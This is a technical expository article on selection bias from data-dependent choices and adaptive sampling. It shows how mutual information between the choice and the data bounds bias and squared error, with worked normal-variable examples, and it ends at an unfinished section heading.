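# Selection bias in adaptive sampling and how mutual information bounds it

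## How a choice made after seeing the data biases the result

Selection bias is the systematic error that arises when someone uses the same data both to choose which quantity to report and to estimate it. A geneticist who tests two thousand genes and publishes the strongest correlation will, on average, publish a number that is too high. The gene ranked first partly because of its real effect and partly because of luck, and the luck will not repeat in a new sample. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Adaptive sampling introduces a related error because early results determine what the experimenter measures next, as in a clinical trial that sends more patients to whichever treatment looks promising. Textbook formulas for averages and error bars assume that the experimenter fixed the question and the sampling plan beforehand. When the data influence either, work in statistics and information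 theory bounds the resulting error using the mutual information between the choice and the data, a measure of how strongly one depends on the other.

### Two hidden values

Someone looks at the values of two independent standard normal variables, φ_1 and φ_2, picks one and reports it. If they had chosen which variable to report before looking, the reported value would average 0 and its square would average 1.

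Suppose the rule is to report the larger. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them:

max(φ_1, φ_2) = (φ_1 + φ_2)/2 + |φ_1 − φ_2|/2

When φ_1 and φ_2 are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the larger value equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. The sum averages 0. The difference is normal with variance 2, and the absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable with standard deviation s averages s√(2/π), so the distance averages 2/√π. Reporting the larger value therefore gives a result that is too high by 1/√π ≈ 0.564 on average, more than half a standard deviation. Its mean square is still 1. The squares of the larger and smaller values add up to φ_1² + φ_2², which averages 2, and each square averages 1 because reversing both signs swaps the two squares without changing the probabilities. The variance is the mean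 square minus the squared bias, so it drops from 1 to 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682.

If the rule is instead to report whichever value is farther from 0, the reported value has mean 0, because reversing both signs leaves the choice unchanged and reverses the sign of the reported value. Its square is the larger of φ_1² and φ_2², which by the same identity averages 1 plus half the average of |φ_1² − φ_2²|. The difference φ_1² − φ_2² factors into (φ_1 − φ_2)(φ_1 + φ_2), a product of two independent normal variables with variance 2 each. The absolute value of each factor averages 2/√π, so the absolute value of the product averages 4/π, and the mean square of the reported value is 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.637.

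Both rules use the same amount of information, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or one bit, because each picks index 1 half the time and the two values fully determine the index. One rule produces a bias of 0.564 and leaves the mean square unchanged, while the other produces no bias but makes the mean square 64 per cent too large. A bias of zero therefore guarantees nothing about the squared error, and the expectation and the second moment need separate bounds.

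The bias in the report equals the change in expectation of an observer who learns only the chosen index. Under the first rule, learning that the index is 1 raises the observer's expectation of φ_1 from 0 to 0.564 and lowers that of φ_2 from 0 to −0.564. Under the second rule, both expectations stay at 0, but the expected square of φ_1 rises from 1 to 1.637 and that of φ_2 falls from 1 to 0.363. A choice that carries no information about the hidden values cannot bias them, so we might hope that a choice that carries little information can bias them only a little.

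### Errors and information in symbols

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, gave this idea a general form. An analyst has a data set D and could compute any of m numbers from it. Call each option a branch. The branch value φ_i is the number that branch i yields on the data at hand, and μ_i is its average over fresh data sets. The selector T is the index of the branch that the analyst ends up reporting; it may depend on the data and on extra randomness such as a coin toss. The selection bias is then

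E[φ_T − μ_T],

and the second moment of the error is E[(φ_T − μ_T)²]. Subtracting μ_T matters, because an analyst who finds a branch with a truly higher mean has made a discovery and not an error. The second moment does not start from zero: a branch fixed in advance already has the ordinary variance of its estimate.

The list of branches has to include everything the analyst might have reported. Russo and Zou imagine two analysts with the same records of 1,000 people, covering the activity of 2,000 genes and body weight at three times. Alice decides beforehand to study the weight change between the first and last weighing, and reports the gene that correlates with it most strongly, so she has 2,000 branches. Bob plots the data, picks the interval that looks most eventful, discards the half of the genes with low activity, and then looks for the strongest correlation. He computes 1,000 correlations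 but has 6,000 branches, because different data could have led him to any gene and any of the three intervals.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the choice is before anyone sees the data:

H(T) = Σ_i P(T = i) ln(1/P(T = i))

The logarithm measures the surprise of selecting index i, which is large when i is rarely selected, and entropy is the average surprise. Entropy is highest, at ln m, when the selector picks each of m branches equally often. If it picks one branch 99 times in 100 and a second branch otherwise, the entropy is about 0.056 nats.

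The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two probability distributions. D(P‖Q) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero if the distributions agree and positive if they differ. In the example, let Q be the distribution of the pair (φ_1, φ_2), and P its distribution once the observer knows that φ_1 is larger. P covers only the half of the plane where φ_1 exceeds φ_2, and its density there is twice Q's, so the log-ratio is ln 2 throughout and D(P‖Q) = ln 2. The order matters, because D(Q‖P) is infinite. Pairs with φ_1 below φ_2 have positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

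*Mutual information* is an average of such divergences. Write φ without an index for the whole list of branch values. Then

I(T; φ) = Σ_i P(T = i) D(law of φ given T = i ‖ law of φ).

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which treats learning agents in terms of information, describes mutual information in the same way, as the divergence between the distribution of one variable with and without conditioning on the other. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric, which is why the backward reading works. It also equals H(T) − H(T | φ), where the conditional entropy H(T | φ) is the unpredictability left in the choice once all the branch values are known. The two rules above leave no unpredictability, so the information equals the entropy H(T). A chooser who reports the larger value with probability 3/4 and the smaller with probability 1/4 leaves 0.562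 nats of unpredictability. The information then falls to 0.131 nats, less than a fifth of what it was, and the bias halves to 0.282.

Two rules of calculation make the quantity usable. The *chain rule* adds up the information in a series of answers Y_1, …, Y_k, counting each one for what it contributes beyond the earlier ones:

I(φ; Y_1, …, Y_k) = I(φ; Y_1) + I(φ; Y_2 | Y_1) + … + I(φ; Y_k | Y_1, …, Y_{k−1})

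Suppose someone asks which of the two normal values is larger and then which has the larger absolute value. The answers are independent, so the second adds another ln 2 nats of information, for a total of 1.386 nats. Together, the answers also reveal the sign of the more extreme value, which neither reveals alone. For example, if both answers are "1", then φ_1 must be positive.

By the *data-processing inequality*, if the choice T depends on the branch values φ only through some intermediate result Y, then I(T; φ) ≤ I(Y; φ), so the choice has no more information about the branch values than Y does. Russo and Zou apply this to an analyst who looks at a clustering plot and uses only the number of clusters, K. However elaborate the plot, a later choice based on K alone has at most H(K) nats of information about the branch values, and H(K) is close to zero when the data are so clearly structured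 that nearly every sample would show the same number of clusters.

The bound on the bias depends on how much information the choice T carries about the branch values φ, which can be far less than the information it carries about the data. For example, biologists often keep only the markers that vary most across samples and then report their averages. This choice depends entirely on the data. But if the measurements are independent and normal with a common mean and variance, the sample variances are independent of the sample averages, so I(T; φ) = 0 and, as Russo and Zou point out, the filter adds no bias.

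### Scale and tails

Mutual information has no units. Multiply every branch value by a thousand and the information stays the same while the bias grows a thousandfold, so any bound must also contain a measure of how widely the values scatter. The usual one is the *sub-Gaussian* parameter. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

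A normal variable with standard deviation σ meets the sub-Gaussian condition with equality, and other sub-Gaussian variables with the same σ have tails at most about as heavy. Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than half the width of its range. Averaging n independent observations divides σ by √n, which is how sample size enters the bounds.

Variance alone would be a poor substitute for the sub-Gaussian condition, as a lottery ticket shows. The ticket pays 1,000 with probability one in a thousand and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 1. A second branch always pays 0. An analyst reports the ticket when it wins and the second branch when it loses. This choice has an entropy of only 0.008 nats because the outcome is nearly always the same, yet the selection bias is 0.999, almost the ticket's entire mean. The ticket is sub-Gaussian because it is bounded, but its parameter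 is in the hundreds, about eight times its standard deviation. A bound that multiplies the information by this parameter holds in this example but is too loose to be informative about a bias of 1.

### Choosing what to report and choosing what to collect

In the cases so far, the data were complete before anyone made a choice. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, distinguish this situation, where the analyst's choices depend on the data, from one where the data collection itself is adaptive. The error can have the opposite sign when the collection is adaptive.

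The two standard normal values φ_1 and φ_2 can also be treated as first draws from two sources. The experimenter takes one more draw from whichever source gave the larger value, then averages the draws from each source. Source 1, fixed in advance as the one of interest, has the larger first draw half the time. In that case its first draw averages 0.564 and its second averages 0, so its sample mean averages 0.282. The other half of the time it gets no second draw, and its sample mean averages −0.564. Overall, the sample mean of source 1 averages −0.141, although its true mean is 0, and the same holds for source 2. Nie and colleagues proved more generally that the sample mean of every option is too low on average, or at best unbiased, if the sampling rule favours options with high averages so far and a passed-over option's results don't influence which of the others gets the draw. Options with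 high early results get more data, which tends to bring their averages back towards the true mean, while options with low early results tend to keep their low averages.

If the experimenter instead reports the source that received the extra draw, the same data give an average of +0.282. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate these effects for multi-armed bandits, the standard model in which an experimenter draws repeatedly from several distributions ("arms") and uses past draws to choose the next arm. Sampling that favours high values biases the sample means downward. Choosing which arm to report because its values are high biases the reported mean upward, and so does stopping the experiment sooner because the values are high. When these effects combine, the net bias can have either sign.

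Bias from adaptive data collection can be treated as bias from choosing which result to report, but this makes the bound harder to apply. Shin and colleagues imagine a table, filled in before the experiment starts, that holds every draw each arm would ever give. The sampling rule decides only which entries the experimenter uncovers. In the small example, the mean of source 1 after one draw and its mean after two draws become two branches, both with true mean 0, and the comparison with source 2 selects between them. The figure of −0.141 is then an ordinary selection bias, and the mutual information between the selection and the two branch values is ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats. In a long experiment, though, there is a branch for every sample size an arm might reach, each with its own spread, so a bound written for averages of a fixed number of observations no longer applies without modification.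 Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) note in a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, that Russo and Zou's bounds cover only a sampling plan set in advance and stopped at a fixed time.

A choice can also carry a lot of information and cause little bias. In the two-normal example, a full bit left one of the two errors unchanged. Russo and Zou give a more extreme example in their appendix, where the value of the first branch is uniform between 0 and 1 and the analyst uses it only to decide which of the other m − 1 branches to report. If all the branch values are independent, the selector carries ln(m − 1) nats, which grows without limit as branches are added, but the bias is exactly zero because all the information is about a value that the analyst never reports. In the lottery-ticket example, by contrast, less than a hundredth of a nat was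 enough for a bias of nearly 1. The information in a choice therefore bounds the bias only under certain conditions on the branch values and on how the data were collected.

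## The inequalities for expectations and second moments

To bound the selection bias, we compare a branch value's average over all data sets with its average over only those data sets that lead the selector to that branch. The Donsker–Varadhan formula uses the KL divergence to limit how far apart these averages can be.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

For two probability laws P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = sup_f { E_P[f] − ln E_Q[exp(f)] }.

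Here E_P and E_Q are averages under P and under Q, and the supremum runs over all functions f for which E_Q[exp(f)] is finite. For any single f the formula gives an inequality:

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)].

This step is a change of measure. P is usually the harder law to work with because it depends on how the selector behaves, while Q is the law of the data before selection. The inequality replaces an average under P with an exponential average under Q, plus the divergence between P and Q.

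The proof takes a few lines. Reweight Q by the factor exp(f) and divide by E_Q[exp(f)], so that the total probability is again 1. Call the new law Q_f. The logarithm of its ratio to Q is f − ln E_Q[exp(f)], and averaging this logarithm under P gives

E_P[f] − ln E_Q[exp(f)] = D(P‖Q) − D(P‖Q_f).

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most D(P‖Q). Equality holds when Q_f equals P, which happens when f is the log-ratio of P to Q.

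The two standard normal values φ_1 and φ_2 show how close a simple f can come to the full divergence. Let Q be the law of φ_1, and let P be its law given that φ_1 is the larger. The density of P at x is 2Φ(x) times that of Q, where Φ(x) is the probability that φ_2 falls below x, and the divergence D(P‖Q) is ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats. The linear function f = λφ_1 has average 0.564λ under P, and ln E_Q[exp(λφ_1)] is λ²/2, so the formula gives D(P‖Q) ≥ 0.564λ − λ²/2. This lower bound is largest at λ = 0.564, where it is 0.159 nats, more than four fifths of the divergence. The bound on bias needs only a linear f.

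### The bound on the bias

Russo and Zou proved that if φ_i − μ_i is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every branch i, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; φ)).

Their proof starts from the definition of mutual information as an average of divergences, one for each branch, with weights P(T = i). Each of these divergences concerns the whole list of branch values, but when T = i the analyst reports only φ_i. Write D_i for the divergence of that one coordinate, D(law of φ_i given T = i ‖ law of φ_i). It is no larger than the divergence of the whole list, because in the Donsker–Varadhan formula the functions of φ_i alone are only some of the functions of φ. Hence

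I(T; φ) ≥ Σ_i P(T = i) D_i.

Next, let Δ_i = E[φ_i | T = i] − μ_i, the average error on branch i when the selector picks it. Insert f = λ(φ_i − μ_i) into the formula. Its average given T = i is λΔ_i, and the sub-Gaussian condition caps the logarithm of the exponential moment at λ²σ²/2, so

D_i ≥ λΔ_i − λ²σ²/2 for every real λ.

The right side is a downward parabola in λ with its peak at λ = Δ_i/σ². At the peak,

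D_i ≥ Δ_i²/(2σ²).

Averaging over the branches, with weights P(T = i), gives

E[Δ_T²] ≤ 2σ² I(T; φ).

The selection bias is E[Δ_T], the average of the Δ_i with the same weights. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so |E[Δ_T]| ≤ √E[Δ_T²] ≤ σ√(2I), where I is short for I(T; φ).

The line before Jensen's inequality is stronger than the final result because it does not let errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose someone reports φ_1 when φ_1 + φ_2 is positive and φ_2 when the sum is negative. The reported values of φ_1 are then too high by 0.564 on average and those of φ_2 are too low by the same amount, so the selection bias is zero. The mean square E[Δ_T²] is still 1/π ≈ 0.318, which is below that line's bound of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

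When someone reports the larger of the two values, σ = 1 and I = ln 2, so the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, while the true bias is 0.564. Most of the gap comes from dropping to one coordinate. Only 0.193 of the 0.693 nats in the choice concern the reported value, and the rest concern the other value. Replacing I with 0.193 would give a bound of 0.62. The small remaining gap comes from using a linear f, which would be exact only if selection shifted the normal curve without changing its shape. Russo and Zou note that dropping to one coordinate loosens the bound, and they suggest working with the D_i directly when the looseness matters. This is harder in practice because the D_i depend on the details of the selection rule, while the full mutual information obeys the chain rule and often has an easy upper bound.

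If each branch value is an average of n independent observations, and single observations are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the bound becomes σ√(2I/n). For example, the share of "yes" answers among 1,000 people has a sub-Gaussian parameter of at most 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.016. If the choice among such shares has 2 nats of mutual information with them, the reported share is biased by at most 0.032, or about three percentage points. The inequality also implies that an average error as large as the branch values' sub-Gaussian parameter requires at least half a nat of mutual information.

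### The bound on the squared error

Nothing in the drop to one coordinate depends on which function of the error comes next, so a quadratic f can take the place of the linear one. This requires a bound on the exponential moment of a square. If Y has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

E[exp(λY²/(2σ²))] ≤ (1 − λ)^(−1/2) for 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, give a short proof that turns the square into a linear term by averaging over an auxiliary normal variable. Let G be standard normal and independent of Y. For any number t, exp(t²/2) is the average of exp(tG). Set t = √λ Y/σ, so that

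E[exp(λY²/(2σ²))] = E[exp(√λ G Y/σ)].

We first average over Y with G fixed. The exponent is linear in Y, so the sub-Gaussian condition bounds this average by exp(λG²/2). Averaging over G then gives (1 − λ)^(−1/2), the exact exponential moment of a squared normal variable, which Duchi also lists in lecture slides on concentration inequalities. Equality holds for normal variables, so no smaller bound holds for all sub-Gaussian variables.

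Now put f = λ(φ_i − μ_i)²/(2σ²) into the change of measure:

(λ/(2σ²)) E[(φ_i − μ_i)² | T = i] ≤ D_i + ½ ln(1/(1 − λ)).

Averaging over branches and multiplying by 2σ²/λ gives, for every λ between 0 and 1,

E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ (2σ²/λ) (I + ½ ln(1/(1 − λ))).

For a fixed λ the right side is a straight line in I, with slope 2σ²/λ. A small λ gives a line that starts close to σ² and climbs steeply. A λ near 1 gives a line that starts high and climbs at little more than 2σ² per nat. Anyone who knows I, or a ceiling on it, can pick the lowest line at that point. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the lowest value is σ²u, where u ≥ 1 solves

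u − 1 − ln u = 2I.

Half of the left side is the KL divergence of a normal law with variance uσ² from one with variance σ² and the same mean. So a choice that carries I nats can raise the mean squared error no further than that same divergence could raise the variance of a normal curve by stretching it. A simpler formula, slightly weaker, follows from the choice λ = 2√I/(1 + 2√I):

E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ σ²(1 + 2√I + 2I).

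Russo and Zou published the bound σ²(1.25 + 10I). Their proof wrongly assumes that (1 − λ)^(−1/2) ≤ exp(10λ²) for all λ from 0 to 0.1. For small λ, the left side is about 1 + λ/2 and the right side about 1 + 10λ², so the inequality fails for positive λ below about 0.05. The error remains in the 2020 journal version. The published bound is still correct, because setting λ = 0.2 in the formula above gives a slightly smaller one, σ²(1.116 + 10I). That value of λ is optimal only when I is about 0.013 nats, and for choices that carry more information, the published bound is several times larger than necessary. The table compares the bounds, with bias in units of σ and second moments in units of σ².

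| Information I (nats) | Bias, √(2I) | Second moment, best λ | Second moment, 1 + 2√I + 2I | Second moment, Russo and Zou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 2.25 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 1.18 | 3.69 | 4.05 | 8.18 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 13.61 | 15.47 | 51.25 |

In the two-normal example, reporting the value farther from 0 gives a second moment of 1.637. The convenient choice λ = 3/4 gives a bound of about 3.70, and the best λ lowers it only to 3.69. As with the bias, much of the excess comes from counting information about the unreported value. Using only the divergence of the reported coordinate, again 0.193 nats, would lower the bound to 2.15. Reporting the larger value gives a second moment of exactly 1 but the same bound of 3.69, because the bound depends on the rule only through the amount of information, which is the same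 for both rules.

The choice λ = 3/4 has another use. Leskelä and Zhukov study the sub-Gaussian norm of a variable, the smallest K for which E[exp(Y²/K²)] ≤ 2, and show that for a centred variable K is at most √(8/3) σ. At that value of K the exponent Y²/K² is the one with λ = 3/4. Starting from K instead of σ, the change of measure gives

E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ K²(I + ln 2)

for any K that satisfies the condition on every branch error φ_i − μ_i. This version doesn't require the errors to average zero, so it also covers estimators with some bias of their own, provided K is large enough to include it.

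Russo and Zou also bound the average absolute error. They compare the tails of |φ_i − μ_i| with normal tails, conclude that the absolute error minus its mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most 36σ, and apply the bias bound to it:

E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ + 36σ√(2I).

The squared bound gives a much smaller constant. An average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, and 1 + 2√I + 2I is at most (1 + √(2I))², so

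E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ(1 + √(2I)).

When the value farther from 0 is selected, the true average absolute error is 2/√π ≈ 1.13. The bound is 43.4 with constant 36 and 2.18 with constant 1, and taking the square root of 3.69 gives a bound of 1.92.

### Why the bias grows like √I and the second moment like I

Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by δ gives it a divergence of δ²/(2σ²) from the original, so halving the shift divides the divergence by four. Other distributions behave similarly under small, smooth changes. The divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so its slope is zero where they agree, and it grows roughly as the square of the change.

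Suppose a chooser reports the larger of φ_1 and φ_2 with probability 1/2 + ε and the smaller otherwise. The bias is 2ε × 0.564 ≈ 1.13ε. The information is close to 2ε² when ε is small, so the bias is about 0.8√I. At ε = 0.01, the choice carries only 0.0002 nats of information but still produces a bias of 0.011. Because the bias scales with the square root of the information, a tenfold cut in bias requires a hundredfold cut in information.

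Large errors follow the same square-root law for a different reason. A standard normal value exceeds a high level x with probability roughly exp(−x²/2), so the surprisal of that event is about x²/2 nats. In Russo and Zou's example, the analyst reports the larger of two branches, one that always equals x and one that is standard normal. The analyst rarely picks the normal branch, but whenever they do, the error is at least x, so the squared error is at least x². As x grows, these rare events account for most of both the entropy of the choice and the mean squared error, and the ratio of the mean squared error to the entropy approaches 2. The slope of 2σ² per nat, which the squared bound approaches as λ nears 1, therefore cannot be lowered.

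The second moment grows like I only when I is large. When I is small, the increase over the ordinary variance also grows like √I, as the term 2√I in the simpler formula suggests. For example, a chooser who reports the value farther from 0 with probability 1/2 + ε raises the second moment from 1 to 1 + 1.27ε, which is about 1 + 0.9√I. The published bound 1.25 + 10I needs no square-root term because its constant is 1.25 instead of 1, which is enough to cover the increase at small I.

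### Branches with different scales or heavier tails

An analyst often chooses among estimates of very different precision, such as averages over large and small groups. If branch i has its own parameter σ_i, the argument for the bias gives |Δ_i| ≤ σ_i√(2D_i) on each branch. Averaging these with weights P(T = i), and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the products of σ_i and √(2D_i), Russo and Zou obtain

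|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ √E[σ_T²] · √(2I).

The mean square E[σ_T²] weights each branch by how often the selector picks it, which can change the bound a lot. In the example with a constant branch at x = 3 and a standard normal branch, the analyst picks the normal branch with probability 0.00135, the choice carries 0.0103 nats, and the true bias is 0.0044. Using σ = 1 for both branches gives a bound of 0.143, about thirty times too high. But the constant branch has σ_1 = 0, so E[σ_T²] is only 0.00135 and the bound drops to 0.0053. The weighting can also raise the bound. Someone who reports the most extreme of many estimates tends to pick noisy ones, and then E[σ_T²] exceeds the plain average of the σ_i². If nobody knows how often the selector picks each branch, the largest σ_i² can safely replace E[σ_T²].

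For squares, the same proof with σ_i in place of σ bounds the standardised error:

E[((φ_T − μ_T)/σ_T)²] ≤ (2/λ)(I + ½ ln(1/(1 − λ))),

provided that every σ_i is positive. Multiplying by the largest σ_i² turns this into a bound on the squared error itself.

Some common variables have tails too heavy for any sub-Gaussian condition, among them waiting times and squares of normal variables. Many of these are *sub-exponential*. A mean-zero variable X is sub-exponential with parameters σ and b if

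E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) whenever |λ| < 1/b.

The proof of the bias bound then runs into a limit, because the best value λ = Δ_i/σ² may lie outside the permitted range. Russo and Zou let λ go to the edge of the range, 1/b, which gives D_i ≥ Δ_i/b − σ²/(2b²). Averaging over the branches and multiplying by b yields

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ bI + σ²/(2b).

This has an obvious weakness at I = 0, where it allows a bias of σ²/(2b) although a choice independent of the values has none. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, removed the weakness by optimising λ within its range. They let ψ_i(λ) be any convex upper bound on ln E[exp(λ(φ_i − μ_i))] that starts at 0 with slope 0, and average these functions over the selector's choices to get ψ̄(λ) = Σ_i P(T = i) ψ_i(λ). The change of measure, averaged over branches with one common λ, then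 gives

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ inf_λ (I + ψ̄(λ))/λ,

where the infimum runs over positive λ in the range that all branches permit. With ψ_i(λ) = λ²σ_i²/2 this reproduces the bound for unequal scales. For sub-exponential variables it gives

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ σ√(2I) if I ≤ σ²/(2b²), and bI + σ²/(2b) otherwise.

A choice that carries little information therefore obeys the same bound as in the sub-Gaussian case, and the heavier tail matters only above the threshold. The two expressions agree there, both being σ²/b. (The corollary as Jiao and colleagues printed it has the powers of b in the threshold and in the added constant the wrong way round. Their general theorem gives the version above, and it is also the only one in which the units match.)

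A closely related condition suits waiting times better. Jiao and colleagues call a variable *sub-gamma* on the right tail, with variance factor σ² and scale c, if ln E[exp(λX)] ≤ λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c. The bias is then at most σ√(2I) + cI. The linear term arises because long waits are less surprising than equally large Gaussian values. An exponential waiting time with mean 1 exceeds x with probability exp(−x), so its surprise, the negative log of that probability, is x rather than roughly x²/2 as for a standard Gaussian. A given amount of information therefore permits a larger error.

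Suppose someone times two independent waits of this kind and reports the longer. The reported wait averages 1.5, a bias of 0.5. Here σ² = 1, c = 1 and I = ln 2, so the sub-gamma bound is 1.87, while the general theorem with the exact exponential moment gives 1.68. If they report the shorter wait instead, the bias is −0.5, and the bound on its size falls to √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. A waiting time can't be negative, so its lower tail is light enough to satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. For skewed variables, it is therefore useful to bound upward and downward bias separately.

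The square of a standard normal variable, minus its mean of 1, is also sub-gamma, with variance factor 2 and scale 2. The bound on the excess over this mean is then 2√I + 2I, which agrees with the simpler formula for the squared error.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs of the bias bounds rest on three conditions.

- Each branch is centred when fixed in advance, meaning that E[φ_i] = μ_i over all data sets, not only those in which the selector picks i. If a fixed branch is off by β_i on average, the selection bias gains an extra term E[β_T] that the mutual information does not limit. Adaptive data collection can cause exactly this, as the earlier example with an extra draw showed.
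- Each branch has light tails, in the sense that some exponential moment of φ_i − μ_i is finite and has a known bound. The condition again concerns the branch before selection. A finite variance alone does not support a bound of the form σ√(2I), because rare and very large values can make the largest of many estimates grow much faster than that.
- The mutual information I(T; φ) is finite. With m branches it is at most ln m, so this is automatic for a finite list. A selector that picks from a continuum, such as a parameter fitted to the data, can carry infinite information, and the inequality then gives no limit at all.

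The squared-error bounds require finite mutual information and a bound on the exponential moment of the squared error. A centred sub-Gaussian branch satisfies the second condition.

The branches may depend on one another in any way, and so may the observations within a data set, as long as the parameter σ accounts for that dependence. Russo and Zou mention time series and network data, where it is unclear how to set aside independent data for validation. The analyst also doesn't have to write down the selection rule if there is another way to bound the information it uses.

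## Reporting the largest of many estimates

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 independent estimates, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around a true value of 0, and reports the largest. By symmetry, each estimate is equally likely to be the largest, and the estimates determine which one is chosen, so the mutual information between the estimates and the choice is ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 nats. This bounds the bias at √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.72 standard deviations. The actual bias, known as the winner's curse, is about 3.24 standard deviations, so the bound is close in this case.

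### A thousand estimates and no real effect

The exact mean of the largest of m standard normal values is an integral, which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives as a special case of a formula for any rank:

E[max] = m ∫ x Φ(x)^(m−1) φ(x) dx

In this formula only, φ(x) is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral has no simple closed form for large m, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) fits the expression (0.2069 ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴ to it. At m = 1,000, this expression gives 3.24, and a companion formula gives a standard deviation of 0.35 for the maximum.

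| Number of estimates, m | True bias | Bound, √(2 ln m) | True bias as share of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 93% |

The bound improves with m because most of the information comes to concern the reported value. Given that branch i wins, its density is mΦ(x)^(m−1) times the normal density, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives a divergence of

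D_i = ln m − 1 + 1/m.

With two estimates, this is 0.193 of the 0.693 nats, as before. With 1,000, it is 5.91 of the 6.91 nats, leaving only one nat about the losers. Shifting the normal curve by 3.24 without changing its shape would account for 5.25 of those 5.91 nats. The rest comes from the change in shape, mainly because the winner's distribution is much narrower than the original.

The mean squared error of the winner is 3.24² + 0.35² ≈ 10.6. The second-moment bound with the best λ gives an upper limit of 17.7, and Russo and Zou's published constants give 70.3.

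These figures scale with the standard error. Suppose Alice searches 2,000 genes in 1,000 people for the strongest correlation with weight change. If no gene had any real association, each sample correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the genes were also independent, the largest correlation would average 3.44 standard deviations, or about 0.11. That is a small correlation, but a single gene chosen in advance would be very unlikely to reach it by chance.

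### Reporting one of the top few

The analyst might instead pick at random among the m₀ highest estimates. The selector is still uniform over all m branches, so H(T) = ln m, but someone who knows every branch value is left with m₀ equally likely choices, so H(T | φ) = ln m₀. The information is the difference, ln(m/m₀), and Russo and Zou conclude that

E[average of the m₀ largest] ≤ σ√(2 ln(m/m₀))

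for any zero-mean sub-Gaussian branches. The result also covers an analyst who publishes the whole top-m₀ list, since the average error over the list equals the expected error of a random entry.

For the top 10 of 1,000 standard normals, the limit on the expected average is 3.03, the same as for the single largest of 100. Russo and Zou show that this limit is close to the true value by splitting the estimates into m₀ groups of equal size and taking the largest from each. These m₀ estimates cannot average more than the overall top m₀. Here, the largest values from ten groups of 100 have an expected average of 2.51, so the true figure, about 2.65, lies between 2.51 and 3.03.

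### Why the squared error of a winner tracks its entropy

The estimates rarely all have the same true value. Suppose they are independent normals with variance 1 and arbitrary means μ_i, and the analyst reports the largest. Russo and Zou proved that, for every number of branches and every set of means,

H(T)/8 − 2.5 ≤ E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ 10 H(T) + 1.5.

The upper half follows from their second-moment bound. The lower half is new, and it means that an unpredictable winner must have a large squared error.

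The surprise of each selection, ln(1/P(T = i)), explains why. The maximum of independent normals with variance 1 has a variance of at most 1 whatever their means, so the winning value usually lands near a typical level. A branch whose mean is g below that level must exceed its mean by about g to win. As in the earlier example with one constant branch, such a win has a surprise of about g²/2 and a squared error of about g². The average surprise is the entropy, so the average squared error is roughly twice the entropy.

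The published constants give loose bounds. With 1,000 equal means, the squared error is 10.6, but the bounds are −1.6 and 70.6. The lower bound stays negative until the entropy exceeds 20 nats, which would require about 485 million equally likely winners.

A short calculation does better. Let a be the median of the maximum. The other branches all stay at or below a at least half the time, so

P(T = i) ≥ ½ P(φ_i > a).

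A standard lower bound on the normal tail then limits the surprise of branch i to 1.71 + (a − μ_i)². The gap a − μ_T is the sum of two terms: the distance from the maximum to its own median, whose mean square is at most 2, and the error φ_T − μ_T. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so

H(T) ≤ 1.71 + 4 + 2 E[(φ_T − μ_T)²].

Rearranging gives a lower limit of H(T)/2 − 2.9. This becomes positive at about 5.8 nats, or some 330 equally likely winners.

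Russo and Zou found the same link for an analyst who reports an estimate chosen at random from those above a high threshold, or a fixed default if there are none. If the estimates are normal with variance 1, and the threshold is high enough that several estimates rarely exceed it at once, the mean squared error is at least H(T). If the estimates are exponential and the default has no error, the bias itself is at least H(T)/2, because the negative log probability of an exponential value grows linearly with its size rather than with its square. Both results hold even if the estimates are correlated.

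### One real signal among a thousand

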